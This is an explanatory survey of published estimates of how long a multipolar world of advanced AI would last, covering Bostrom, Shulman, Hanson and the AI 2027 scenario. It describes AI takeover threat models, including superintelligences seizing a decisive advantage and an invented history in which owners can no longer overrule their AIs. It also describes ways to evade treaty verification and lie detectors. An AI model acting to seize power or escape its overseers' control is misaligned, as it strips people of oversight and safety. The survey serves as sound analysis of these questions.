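# Published estimates of how long a multipolar world of advanced AI would last

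## What is being estimated, and when does the clock start and stop?

In writing about advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a multipolar world is one with several powerful AI systems, or several groups that own such systems, none of which can control the others. The alternative is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. Researchers have long disagreed about which of the two advanced AI would bring. Fewer have asked how long a multipolar world would last if it came first. The answer matters to anyone planning laws, treaties or safety work for such a world, because they would have no time for any of these if it lasted a few weeks, but a whole historical era to plan for if it lasted a century.

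The published material comes mainly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, the technologist Eric Drexler, and recent AI scenarios, which are detailed fictional histories of the near future. Their figures can't be compared directly because these writers start and stop the clock at different events, and some never meant to give a duration.

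### Four terms

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 17* (2015), a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the simplest definition of a multipolar scenario, which is a situation in which no single agent takes over the world. It may arise by itself, or people may arrange it for safety. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a spectrum from a single superintelligent system under one global authority to a diverse network of AI agents, people and hybrids, with cases in between such as a few governments that each run a national AI project. The same essay notes that the world is already multipolar, since rival powers hold weapons that could destroy civilization. Estimates therefore have to start the clock at some event in the history of AI rather than on the day the world became multipolar.

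*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order whose top agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would all qualify. So would a moral code that enforces itself, for example by telling its followers to favour other followers. Once enough agents have joined and can check who complies, the rest do better by joining too. If the code is prescriptive enough, the world then acts as one agency although no one has conquered it. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems.

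*What is an AI singleton?*, from the textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, defines the word more narrowly, as one AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans. If three AI powers enter a binding agreement that none of them can leave, the multipolar world ends that day under Bostrom's definition but continues under the textbook's. Bostrom's broader definition suits a question about duration better, because such an agreement does end the rivalry. His singleton hypothesis holds that a singleton will more likely than not form eventually, but it doesn't say when.

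A party has a decisive strategic advantage if it could bring about a singleton by force. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as enough strategic superiority for complete world domination, and notes that this is relative, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require much more power than destruction does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a very advanced AI system might give its owner a decisive advantage over competitors who have today's AI, but not over competitors whose systems are only slightly behind. On that view, the size of the leader's lead matters more than how advanced its AI is.

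Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, include duration in the definition, which requires that the holder can secure its preferred outcomes and sustain that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that anyone could reach this position, because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory attack to below disastrous levels. They add that rivals might expect an American advantage to be temporary.

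A party can have the advantage without using it. In the discussion under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader suggested that the United States may have had such an advantage during its early atomic monopoly but did not use it. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that the destruction of a few cities would not have crippled it. If the first reader is right, a multipolar world in the strict sense, with no party *able* to control the others, could end years before a singleton formed, or without one ever forming.

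Takeoff, the last of the four terms, is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Bostrom measures it in clock time. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* lists this alongside several other definitions. Christiano, for instance, calls a takeoff slow if world economic output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has measured the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them.

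None of these quantities measures how long a multipolar world would last. Several powers may remain after a fast takeoff if they all go through it together, and a slow takeoff may give the leader decades to buy out or subdue the rest.

### Where the clock starts

Authors commonly start the clock at the first human-level AI, the first superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks), or the first emulations (software copies of particular human brains that think and work as those people would).

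The arrival of human-level AI is hard to date. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports researcher Tobias Baumann's argument that AI is likely to surpass people in some domains and not in others, so there is no single moment when it reaches human level. Hanson likewise treats AI as an input to the economy, like electricity, rather than as an invention with a single date. Forecasters respond by choosing narrower milestones. For example, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a milestone for the full automation of coding, well short of superintelligence. A milestone's definition can also change its date. Open Philanthropy's milestones require both an AI that is good enough at the tasks and enough computing power to run a copy for every worker it would replace. The second condition may be met later than the first.

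The clock could also start with emulations. A commenter on Grace's guide to multipolar scenarios pointed out that a world of human-level emulations could be highly multipolar well before anyone knew how to build a superintelligence. Counting from emulations may therefore include years that counting from superintelligence leaves out.

Whichever event an author picks to start the clock, a strict count would begin when the second system of its kind arrives, because coexistence takes at least two parties. Counting from the first system instead makes little difference if the two arrive within weeks of each other, but if they are years apart, the leader may already have stopped anyone else from catching up, leaving no coexistence to measure.

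### Where it stops

One possible ending is that a single party dominates the rest. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which the first actor to develop superintelligence uses its advantage to stop all other AI programmes by force, and its dominance becomes permanent because no one else can catch up.

The rivals may instead merge by agreement. Bostrom's self-enforcing code is an abstract example, and the scenario *AI 2027* has a more concrete one. As its co-author Eli Lifland retold it on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), the United States and China agree to make new chips that will run only AIs with a blend of the two sides' goals. Domination and merger both produce a singleton, and "consolidation" covers both.

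Humanity may also lose control or die out while several AI systems still exist. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, warns that the existence of many AIs does not guarantee that they will serve human interests or stay under human control. He compares humanity to the other hominid species that once shared the planet with *Homo sapiens*. Those species gained little from competition among modern humans. Although this ending is final for people, the multipolar world may continue among the AI systems, so a duration measured to this point is only a minimum for that world.

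Other accounts stop the clock when another technological era begins. Hanson reads economic history as a series of growth modes, each faster than the one before, so an age of emulations could give way to something else as farming gave way to industry. An estimate of when that happens gives the end date of an era but leaves open whether the next one would have one power or many.

Many descriptions of a multipolar world include no ending. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gathers several, including Drexler's comprehensive AI services, a model in which general capability comes from many task-focused systems rather than one agent. These descriptions explain how coexistence could work, but they don't predict persistence. A prediction of persistence, meaning that the multipolar world continues because no party is able or willing to end it, needs a separate argument.

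### One story, several durations

An invented history shows how much the choice of start and end events matters. In January 2030 three companies build AI that matches a skilled person at any desk job. In January 2036 all three systems become superintelligent. A year later their owners discover that they can no longer overrule the systems. In January 2040 the three systems bind themselves to a common set of goals, forming a singleton.

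| Clock starts with | Stops at loss of human control (2037) | Stops at merger (2040) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI (2030) | 7 years | 10 years |
| Superintelligence (2036) | 1 year | 4 years |

Two authors could agree on every event in this history and still publish figures of one year and ten years, and a reader would think they disagreed tenfold. The takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence lasted six years, which matches none of the four figures.

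### Four grades of evidence

Published durations also differ in how directly their authors gave them. The best are stated estimates, in which the author names a period and says how long it would last, in words or numbers, ideally with a range or a probability.

A narrative gives a duration less directly. The rivals arrive in one year and come to an end in another, and the reader has to subtract one date from the other. The author chose both dates, but perhaps separately and for the sake of the plot.

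Some durations have to be calculated from a mechanism the author describes. Suppose an author holds that rivals coexist until the leader's AI is 100 times as productive as the next best, that they start level, and that the ratio doubles every six months. After *t* months the ratio is 2^(*t*/6), which reaches 100 at about 40 months. If the doubling takes a year instead, the answer is about 80 months. Readers can check an implied duration in a way that they can't check a plot, but it is no more reliable than its weakest assumption. It also needs a label showing who did the arithmetic, because the author never stated the figure and might reject it.

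The remaining grade covers sources that give no figure, such as Bostrom's 2017 paper. In it, he doubts that a balance of power among AIs would last even if it protected human interests for a while, and he finds its survival especially questionable without a state strong enough to regulate them. Any number attached to that doubt would be invented.

### Why a scenario's date is weaker than a forecast

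A date in a scenario deserves less weight than a forecast with a probability, and the *AI 2027* team has been open about the reasons. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as it could be at its level of detail. But each added detail makes the whole story less likely. A story with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has about a 33% chance of coming true in full. Lifland recalled that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals it chose for the AIs, a central detail of the story. An estimate of duration can still be right when many details are wrong, but it depends on both the event that starts the clock and the event that stops it.

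Writing down the most likely event at each step does not solve the problem. Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The event is unlikely in any given month, so a story built month by month would never include it. Similarly, if rivalry between AI powers had a 3% chance of collapsing each month, it would more likely than not end within 23 months, but a story built this way would show the rivals coexisting forever.

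Lifland said that moving the takeoff to another year, or making it twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting, and the team made few such changes. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median for the intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 when the scenario came out. The year 2027 was still close to the team's mode, the single most likely year. The mode can fall well before the median, the date with even odds on either side. Several newspapers nevertheless reported the scenario's year as a confident prediction and then compared it with later figures of a different kind.

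Another of Lifland's admissions matters more for estimating how long a multipolar world would last. The scenario has one American company clearly in the lead, which seemed natural when the team began writing in early 2024. The race looked closer by the time of publication, but the team kept the single leader because changing this would have affected the whole story. The single leader therefore partly reflects the difficulty of rewriting the scenario, which makes it weaker evidence about how many powers there would be.

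Forecasts with probabilities have faults too. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the AI Futures Model and found that changing one parameter could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The parameter determines whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and METR suspects that task length is too poorly defined a measure to settle that question. Unlike a scenario writer, who has to pick a year, a forecaster can at least publish this uncertainty as a range of dates.

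## How long did Bostrom think a multipolar outcome would last?

Bostrom never forecast how long a multipolar world would last. In his 2005 paper on the singleton, he argued that a singleton would probably form, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) he described how a multipolar world could arise and three ways it could later end, but he gave no dates in either. He gave lengths of time only for a takeoff, the gap between rival projects and, in one illustration, the work that superintelligent researchers might need to do to reach a breakthrough. These help to show under what conditions a multipolar period would be short.

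He also wrote little about the subject. The index of LessWrong's *Reading Group* posts lists 29 weeks on the book, of which three deal with multipolar outcomes and only one, in January 2015, deals with how such an outcome might end. Katja Grace, who ran the group, warned in *Superintelligence 17* that the book's brief treatment probably did not reflect a wider consensus that a singleton was more likely or more important. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), most discussion of AI, at least until recently, has nevertheless assumed that a single system will take over the world. The essay's alternative is a rough equilibrium, or "at least a long period", with many AIs of similar power, but it gives no figure for "long" either.

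### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom calls the singleton hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it more likely true than not. His main evidence is that political units have grown. People once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and they have since added multinational organisations, regional alliances and some forms of global governance. If the trend continues, it ends with a single unit.

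Bostrom lists better surveillance, reliable lie detection, communication technologies and AI as developments that could help a singleton form. A catastrophe might also build support for a world authority, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. But cryptography may make central control harder as more of life moves online, and people who think a singleton is too dangerous may resist it. In an early mailing-list post, Bostrom wrote that several paths might be possible after the singularity, and that human choices made beforehand might determine which one was taken. If so, predicting when a singleton would form would also require predicting those choices.

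Political units have tended to grow larger over history, but nobody could tell from this trend whether the next step would take ten years or a thousand. The passage from bands to nation states took more than ten thousand years and included long reversals, such as the break-up of the western Roman Empire. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because colonial empires broke up into separate states.

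A better reason to expect a singleton eventually is that it might never end once it formed. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and other security technologies could let a singleton prevent every internal challenge. A lasting singleton would have to form only once, so a multipolar world would have to keep avoiding consolidation. A commenter on Grace's guide to decisive strategic advantage argued similarly that if no AI gained such an advantage at the outset, one could still gain it later, and that no other arrangement was clearly as stable over billions of years.

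This argument supports the claim that a singleton will form eventually, but it doesn't give a date. If rivals had a 1% chance of consolidating each year, a singleton would more likely than not form within 69 years. If the chance were 1% per century, that would take 6,900 years, and the hypothesis would still be true.

The chance of a singleton forming may also fall with time. Under Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Once rivals had settled distant places, perhaps no one could bring them under a single authority. A multipolar world that survived until then might last indefinitely.

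"More likely than not" also covers worlds where a singleton forms during the takeoff, before it has any rivals, so it is not an estimate of how often multipolar worlds consolidate. If, for illustration, a singleton had a 40% chance of forming that way, the hypothesis as a whole would pass 50% if slightly more than one in six of the remaining worlds ever consolidated. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still expect most multipolar worlds to last forever.

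Bostrom allows a singleton to contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, so many powerful AIs could go on existing after the multipolar period had ended. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the familiar picture of one titanic mind absorbing all cognition is almost certainly wrong. They could be right without contradicting Bostrom.

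### Whether there are rivals at the start

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom first considers whether the takeoff would leave the world with several powers at all. His answer depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leading project and the next one. According to Grace's summary of his fifth chapter, that gap ranged from a few months to a few years in past technology races. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union.

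| Takeoff | Length | With a gap of months to a few years | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | The leader finishes before the next project starts | One dominant project |
| Moderate | Months or years | The takeoffs may or may not overlap | Either |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Several projects go through together | Several powers |

Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, asks the questions in the same order. He first asks whether the takeoff will be hard or soft and then, only if it is soft, whether a global hegemon will emerge.

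Overlapping takeoffs do not guarantee rivalry, because if progress speeds up along the way, a project that starts slightly later may still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. Suppose each takeoff lasts a year, most of the gain comes in the last three months, and the second project starts four months late. The takeoffs overlap for eight months, but when the leader finishes, the second project still has most of its gain ahead of it.

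The gap can also change. Ideas spread between projects, and a government that expects an intelligence explosion may take over the leading project, although it might not find a small secret one. Bostrom thinks a rival that watched the leader closely could still need months to change its approach. A commenter under Grace's guide asked why a rival with the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another commenter answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology would not win, and that the code might suit only the leader's computers.

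Christiano, in a guest contribution to the same guide, doubted that a small project could get far enough ahead, because new technologies usually spread. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. A commenter objected that overpowering the world's armies might be enough, which would require a much smaller gain. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone, but he thought such a jump unlikely.

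They disagree about how many powers would emerge from the takeoff. How long those powers would coexist is a separate question, which depends partly on whether a leading power would act on its advantage.

### Why a leader might hold back

An article in Dialogue Review says "quintessentially human considerations" restrained the United States during its atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949, and suggests that a similarly dominant AI might face few such barriers.

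One reason Bostrom gives for human restraint is aversion to risk. The government of a secure and prosperous country has a lot to lose and may care much less about gaining the rest of the world. One member of Grace's group illustrated this with a 50/50 gamble between global hegemony and destruction. The United States would probably have refused it, but an AI that was not averse to risk and wanted the resources of the whole reachable universe might accept.

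People who plan a takeover also have to worry about each other. Bostrom imagines a group of a hundred, sixty of whom could seize power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, so all hundred have some reason to keep to the existing rules. Leaders may also have moral scruples, balk at the cost of a takeover or be unsure that they have the advantage.

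Many of these reasons would apply less to an AI, particularly if its copies shared its goals and did not need to fear one another. Bostrom therefore thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton.

*Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* applies a similar doubt to nations. It describes a period in which relative power shifts so drastically that the situation can't last long. On this account, it is implausible that several groups would each hold a decisive advantage at different times without any of them using it to entrench itself. The American atomic monopoly is a counterexample only if it gave the United States a decisive advantage. Even then, four years of restraint by one country is weak evidence that others would hold back for decades.

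### A second transition

The last part of chapter 11 considers a world where several powers remain after the takeoff. Bostrom concludes that a singleton could still develop, but not that such a world would soon unite. Summaries can make him sound more certain. The blog Productivity Readers, in its chapter summary *Superintelligence* (2020), calls it "still likely" that one of the systems would form a singleton.

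One route is another technological transition, large and steep enough to give one of the powers a decisive advantage. In Bostrom's main example, a world of emulations carries on with AI research until one group builds an AI that can improve itself. A breakthrough in nanotechnology or some unforeseen military technology could have the same effect.

Bostrom comes closest to giving a duration in a scenario where two projects go through the takeoff a few days apart, slowly enough that the leader never gains a decisive advantage along the way. Both become superintelligent, with one still a few days ahead. Their research may now run thousands or millions of times as fast as human research, so the next breakthrough might take days, hours or minutes. The same few days' lead could then give the leader a decisive advantage.

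This implies that the multipolar world would last a few days or less after the takeoff ends. But Bostrom offers the scenario as an illustration, without a probability, and he gives the main reason to doubt it himself, which is that if spying and imitation speed up as much as research does, the second project will catch up just as quickly. The second transition has to be fast relative to everything else happening at the time, which becomes harder as everything else speeds up. Research that depends on physical experiments or new factories might also speed up much less.

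Bostrom also speculates that powers would be more willing to use an advantage that arose in a second transition, because they would have superintelligent advice about their options. If the decision makers were digital, they could keep backup copies of themselves, so the threat of a counterattack that killed nine-tenths of them would deter them much less.

If emulations come first, the multipolar period on this route lasts about as long as they take to develop a much more powerful kind of AI. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* remarked that an emulation world would not necessarily be multipolar for very long, because AI research would still be possible. Another suggested that continual redistribution and population growth might delay difficult AI research by leaving nobody with enough spare capital for it. Neither gave a number. Hanson estimated that the age of emulations would last a year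 or two, but he was not predicting that it would end in a singleton.

### Superorganisms

Consolidation could also happen if size became less of a disadvantage. As organisations grow, they spend more on supervising people who have their own aims, and lose more to shirking, theft and internal factions. Large states also risk revolt or secession. Bostrom suggests that digital minds could avoid many of these problems by forming superorganisms, groups of copies that share the same goals.

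Bostrom draws on *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010). Carl Shulman wrote the paper as a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. The paper assumes that emulations are cheap to copy and can do almost any job. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves, mainly by accepting deletion, for the group's shared aims.

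A group of emulations that accepts deletion can produce far more. It could save a worker's state at peak concentration, load a fresh copy for each short task and delete that copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold on tasks under an hour. The group could also test training methods or changes to the emulation software on thousands or millions of copies, build the next generation from those that did best, and delete the rest. Emulations that cared about their individual survival would want to escape both practices.

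Deletion also keeps the group loyal. Its leaders can test a saved emulation exhaustively before they trust it, then keep its values from drifting by replacing each working copy with a fresh one after a short time. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies that all wanted the same thing. It could even assign one copy to each of the other residents, to watch and regulate them in great detail.

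Shulman describes several ways emulations might come to accept this. Some people already think a psychologically similar copy preserves everything that matters about them. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the original body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other emulations might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts death for a country. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies to care about one another.

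Competition would then spread the trait. If emulations could earn more than the rent of their hardware, more copies would appear until wages fell to that level. After that, even a modest productivity advantage would let one lineage outbid the others for hardware, and emulations that refused deletion could no longer afford to run. A country could ban superorganisms, but in an economy that doubled every few weeks it might soon fall behind one that allowed them. A country with a large enough lead could disarm the rest.

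A superorganism might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, each of which could destroy the other with a first strike but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. If the inhabitants care about their own lives, each of them faces a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace the lost inhabitants on new hardware built from captured resources, and it would regard their loss as no worse than everyday deletion.

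Shulman does not say how long any of this would take. He gives doubling times of weeks, but the duration also depends on the difference in growth rates between countries, which he does not specify. If the leading country doubled its output every three weeks and its closest rival every four, the ratio between them would double every 12 weeks and reach ten to one in about 40 weeks. If both doubled every three weeks, the ratio would never change. The multipolar period could therefore last less than a year or have no end.

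Several of the argument's premises are doubtful. Emulations may not arrive first, or at all. In the LessWrong discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, one participant thought they probably would not come first. This objection has limited force because the argument depends mainly on minds being cheap to copy. Shulman applied the same reasoning to intelligent software in general in an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010).

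Hanson raised a more serious difficulty in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. Species and human organisations often enforce shared values on a small scale, but much less on a large one. A team is more united than a nation, and a nation more than the world. Hanson doubted that copying minds would easily change this. Copies doing different jobs have to adapt to those jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that keeps resetting to a single saved version avoids drift, but it may innovate much less, and its all-purpose worker may be worse at each job than a specialist.

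Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains Shulman describes. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Clans would need property rights anyway to stop them from robbing or enslaving each other, and extending those rights to members of the same clan would take little extra effort. He concludes that emulation organisations might be somewhat larger than human ones but would have no particular reason to grow until they covered the world.

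A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post added that copies with shared values would still compete with one another if those values put the individual first. Shulman's definition of a superorganism avoids this problem by requiring members to put the group first. But that loyalty doesn't extend to other groups, so two superorganisms may be as hostile to each other as any two states.

Shulman's example of war also assumes that only one side has backups. A defender made of copies could hide some of them, so a first strike would not destroy it completely. The attacker's own backups would make it fear retaliation less, but it would also have less hope of winning. Two superorganisms might fight more often than two human states without eliminating each other.

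Hanson's objections are strongest against the last step, from large groups to a single one. Bostrom is also cautious about this step, and allows that machine intelligence could lead to fragmentation instead. He argues mainly that such a great upheaval makes possible political arrangements that would otherwise be very unlikely. Shulman thinks superorganisms would tend to prevail unless some form of global governance could control the competition. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant proposed a monopolies commission for this purpose, then accepted that a commission able to overcome any local challenge would itself be a singleton.

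### Unification by treaty

Rivals might also unite by agreement. Bostrom points out that they would have a lot to gain, since they could avoid wars and arms races, settle space at a sensible pace and take time to check new AI designs before using them. Any power that would be content with a modest share of the future should prefer a guaranteed share to a fight in which it might get nothing. But countries already pass up large gains of this kind because they can't be sure others will keep their word.

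Verification is the first obstacle. Two nuclear powers might both be better off without their bombs, yet each would fear that the other had hidden some. Inspectors cost money and may steal secrets. Advanced AI would improve both inspection and concealment, and Bostrom does not claim to know which would improve more. Digital minds could design a weapon or a new AI behind layers of encryption, leaving little physical trace. One of Grace's readers similarly argued that a country that breaks a nuclear agreement needs reactors and fissile material, whereas one that leaves a joint AI project might need only some stolen thumb drives.

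Reliable lie detectors would help, since inspectors could ask officials whether they knew of any violation. But Bostrom describes how a leader could evade them by ordering subordinates to cheat and to keep it secret even from the leader, then erasing the memory of having given the order. Regularly testing officials for any intention to cheat would make this harder, but only if the tests began before anyone could set it up.

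In Shulman's more elaborate proposal, joint teams with copies from every party to the treaty would carry out the inspections inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. Each member could raise the alarm independently. Members could send only public messages too short to contain codes, and would regularly be reset to an earlier saved state so that they could not take secrets back to their own side. This deals well with the fear of spying, but does less about computers the inspectors never find out about.

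Detecting a treaty violation may not be enough. A wronged party can usually threaten to leave the treaty, but the threat is useless if the cheater has already gained a winning advantage. Bostrom's solution is an independent agency with enough force to overrule any signatory. The signatories could design its goals together, provided they knew how to give an AI goals they could rely on. If they succeeded, the agency would be the core of a singleton.

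The parties would still have to agree on terms. After the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to put nuclear technology under international control. The Soviet Union refused, and a member of Grace's group thought this was because communist countries could be outvoted in the United Nations. Superintelligent negotiators might reach a deal much faster than diplomats, but they could also be better at holding out for a larger share. Bostrom doesn't say how long the negotiations would take, and his argument doesn't imply a length.

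## Why did Hanson expect the age of emulations to last a year or two?

Bostrom gave no length for a multipolar world. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson works out what a society of emulations, or ems, would be like, and expects their era to last a year or two in total. He repeated the figure in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) and added that something else may happen afterwards, "I know not what". He attached no probability to the estimate.

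Hanson based this estimate mainly on the history of economic growth. He combined a forecast of how fast an em economy would grow with a guess at how much it would grow before something else replaced it.

### An economy that makes its own workers

Hanson assumes that engineers will learn to copy a brain into a computer before they understand how the brain works. They could run the emulation faster or slower, duplicate it or erase it, but they couldn't redesign it beyond a few tweaks.

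Firms today can build machines quickly but can't build people to go with them, so most growth comes from making the machines better. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that if factories could turn out workers as fast as other goods, the economy could plausibly double every month. His 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, adds that computing gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, so workers made of computers would get cheaper at the same pace as computing.

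As ems multiply, their wages fall to about the cost of running one. Humans can't live on that, so they retire on their investments. Most wages go to about 1,000 clans, each made up of all the copies of one person. Ems crowd into a few dense cities, partly because a typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human. At that speed, two ems more than 15 kilometres apart would notice a delay when they met in virtual reality.

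A year or two of calendar time would therefore feel to a typical em like one or two thousand years, and an em could finish a century-long career in about five weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016) gives a similar conversion of about a thousand em years to two human years.

### Counting the doublings

Hanson's growth modes correspond to the eras of foraging, farming and industry, and in his account the economy doubled at a fairly steady rate within each. In the table below, the era lengths come from his blog post *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, the doubling times from his talk, and the last column from the IEEE Spectrum article.

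| Era | Length | Doubling time | Length divided by doubling time | Doublings Hanson counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 2 million years | About 250,000 years | 8 | 9 |
| Farming | 7,000 to 10,000 years | About 1,000 years | 7 to 10 | 7 |
| Industry | 160 to 240 years so far | About 15 years | 11 to 16 | 10 by 2008 |

If the economy also doubled seven to 16 times in the em era, once a month, the era would last seven to 16 months. Hanson himself supposes, more loosely, that the em economy might double about ten times within a year or two and then be ready for another change.

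Sixteen doublings, the top of the range, is too high a count for the industrial era so far, because the industrial economy did not double every 15 years from the start. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. In one fit, output doubled about every 58 years after 1730 and reached the 15-year rate only around 1903. The growth attributed to these two phases adds up to about nine and a half doublings by 2000, close to the ten in his article. But the industrial era isn't over, so its final count will be higher. Hanson also considers an earlier era, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about 16 times before humans appeared. If the industrial and em eras each lasted 16 doublings too, the em era would take 16 months.

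### Would the economy double every month?

The calculation also depends on the doubling time. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, growth became about 250 times as fast with farming and 60 times as fast with industry, so a similar jump would give an economy that doubled every week to every month. But dividing a current doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives a longer range, from about three weeks to three months.

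The article's range instead fits a starting doubling time of about six years. In the statistical model Hanson prefers, industry's underlying doubling time is six years, but the economy was still growing more slowly because the change from farming was only half complete. World economic growth has not since sped up towards that rate. At about 3% a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

With the 15-year figure, ten doublings would take between seven months and two and a half years. Hanson's estimate of "a year or two" still falls within this corrected range. A doubling time of a week fits less well, because it would end the era in ten weeks.

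The choice of model makes a much bigger difference. In Hanson's preferred model, the economy would next double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, so 10 doublings would take three to five months. His other fit splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps. If the next jump resembled one of those, the economy would double every one or four years, and 10 doublings would take 10 or 40 years. Hanson himself considered a slow case of 20 doublings of two years each, and remarked that even this era would last only 40 years. He instead suggested a doubling time of days in the abstract of a later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*.

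History alone is therefore consistent with anything from weeks to decades. Hanson has a separate reason for choosing a figure near a month. He estimates that today's factories take a few weeks to produce their own mass. This supports his figure only if ems can run the whole supply chain, including mines and power stations, at a similar pace.

The economist Bryan Caplan rejected the whole range in a 2016 post on Econlib. He wrote that world output would never double in a year, let alone a month, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, asked him in the comments to name a bottleneck that no technology could overcome. Caplan's objection is strong against monthly doubling, but if he is right, the em era would last longer, because ten doublings would take more than a decade.

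### Counting people

Hanson's second reason for the figure is that each era had a similar total number of people. By his count, 50 to 100 billion humans were born between 10,000 years ago and 1750, about as many near-humans in the million years before that, and about 20 billion humans since. If the em era also had tens of billions of lives, its much larger and faster population would reach that total quickly.

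Turning that into a length of time requires assumptions about how many ems there are and how long each one lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that five billion ems are alive on average and that each works for five weeks of calendar time before a successor takes over. About 50 billion would then live each year, and the era would reach 50 to 100 billion lives in one to two years. That matches Hanson's figure, but other reasonable assumptions give different results. Many ems would be short-lived copies that end after an hour's task, and if each of them counted as a person, the era would be over almost at once.

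The pattern also conflicts with another that Hanson notes, in which the population of a typical community roughly squared from each era to the next. That suggests em communities of about a trillion, so a single community would hold at least ten times as many people as he allots to a whole era.

The two bases give different answers for the present industrial era. It has already lasted longer than foraging or farming did if measured in doublings, but it is far from over if measured by population. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, the number of people born in it would take more than two centuries to reach even 50 billion.

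### Waiting for ordinary AI

Hanson has also estimated a similar length without comparing eras. In his talk, he reports asking AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their field had come in that time. They typically said it had come 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability, with no acceleration, which implies that the whole path would take two to four centuries.

Three centuries is 20 doublings of the economy at the present rate. If ems arrived when ordinary AI was halfway to human level, ten doublings would remain, and they would take ten months if the economy doubled every month. Hanson thinks that about half of em growth might come from making more ems, which does not advance AI research. In that case, the economy would double 20 times over 20 months before ordinary AI caught up.

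Critics replied that ordinary AI would arrive hours after the first ems, because a million brilliant ems could work on it at a million times human speed. Hanson answered that those million ems would cost as much to run as a trillion ems at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them. Adding researchers also brings diminishing returns. He says progress in some fields has risen with roughly the square root of the number of researchers, so a hundred times as many would make progress only ten times as fast. He also thinks most useful innovation comes from people who build and use things, not from formal research.

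This is the best of the three derivations because it names the event that ends the era and gives a reason for the delay. But recent history has also weakened it the most, since it depends on ordinary AI being far behind when ems arrive.

### What would be over

All of these calculations estimate when the period in which ems do most of the work and the economy doubles about once a month will end, not when rivalry will end. In *A Post-Em-Era Hint*, Hanson guesses at what might help bring about the next period. He notes that new ways to calculate and communicate spread in the middle of each past era, as writing and mathematics did among farmers. Ems might likewise develop a language for sharing brain states, or better markets for pooling their beliefs. He calls this a weak inference from three data points.

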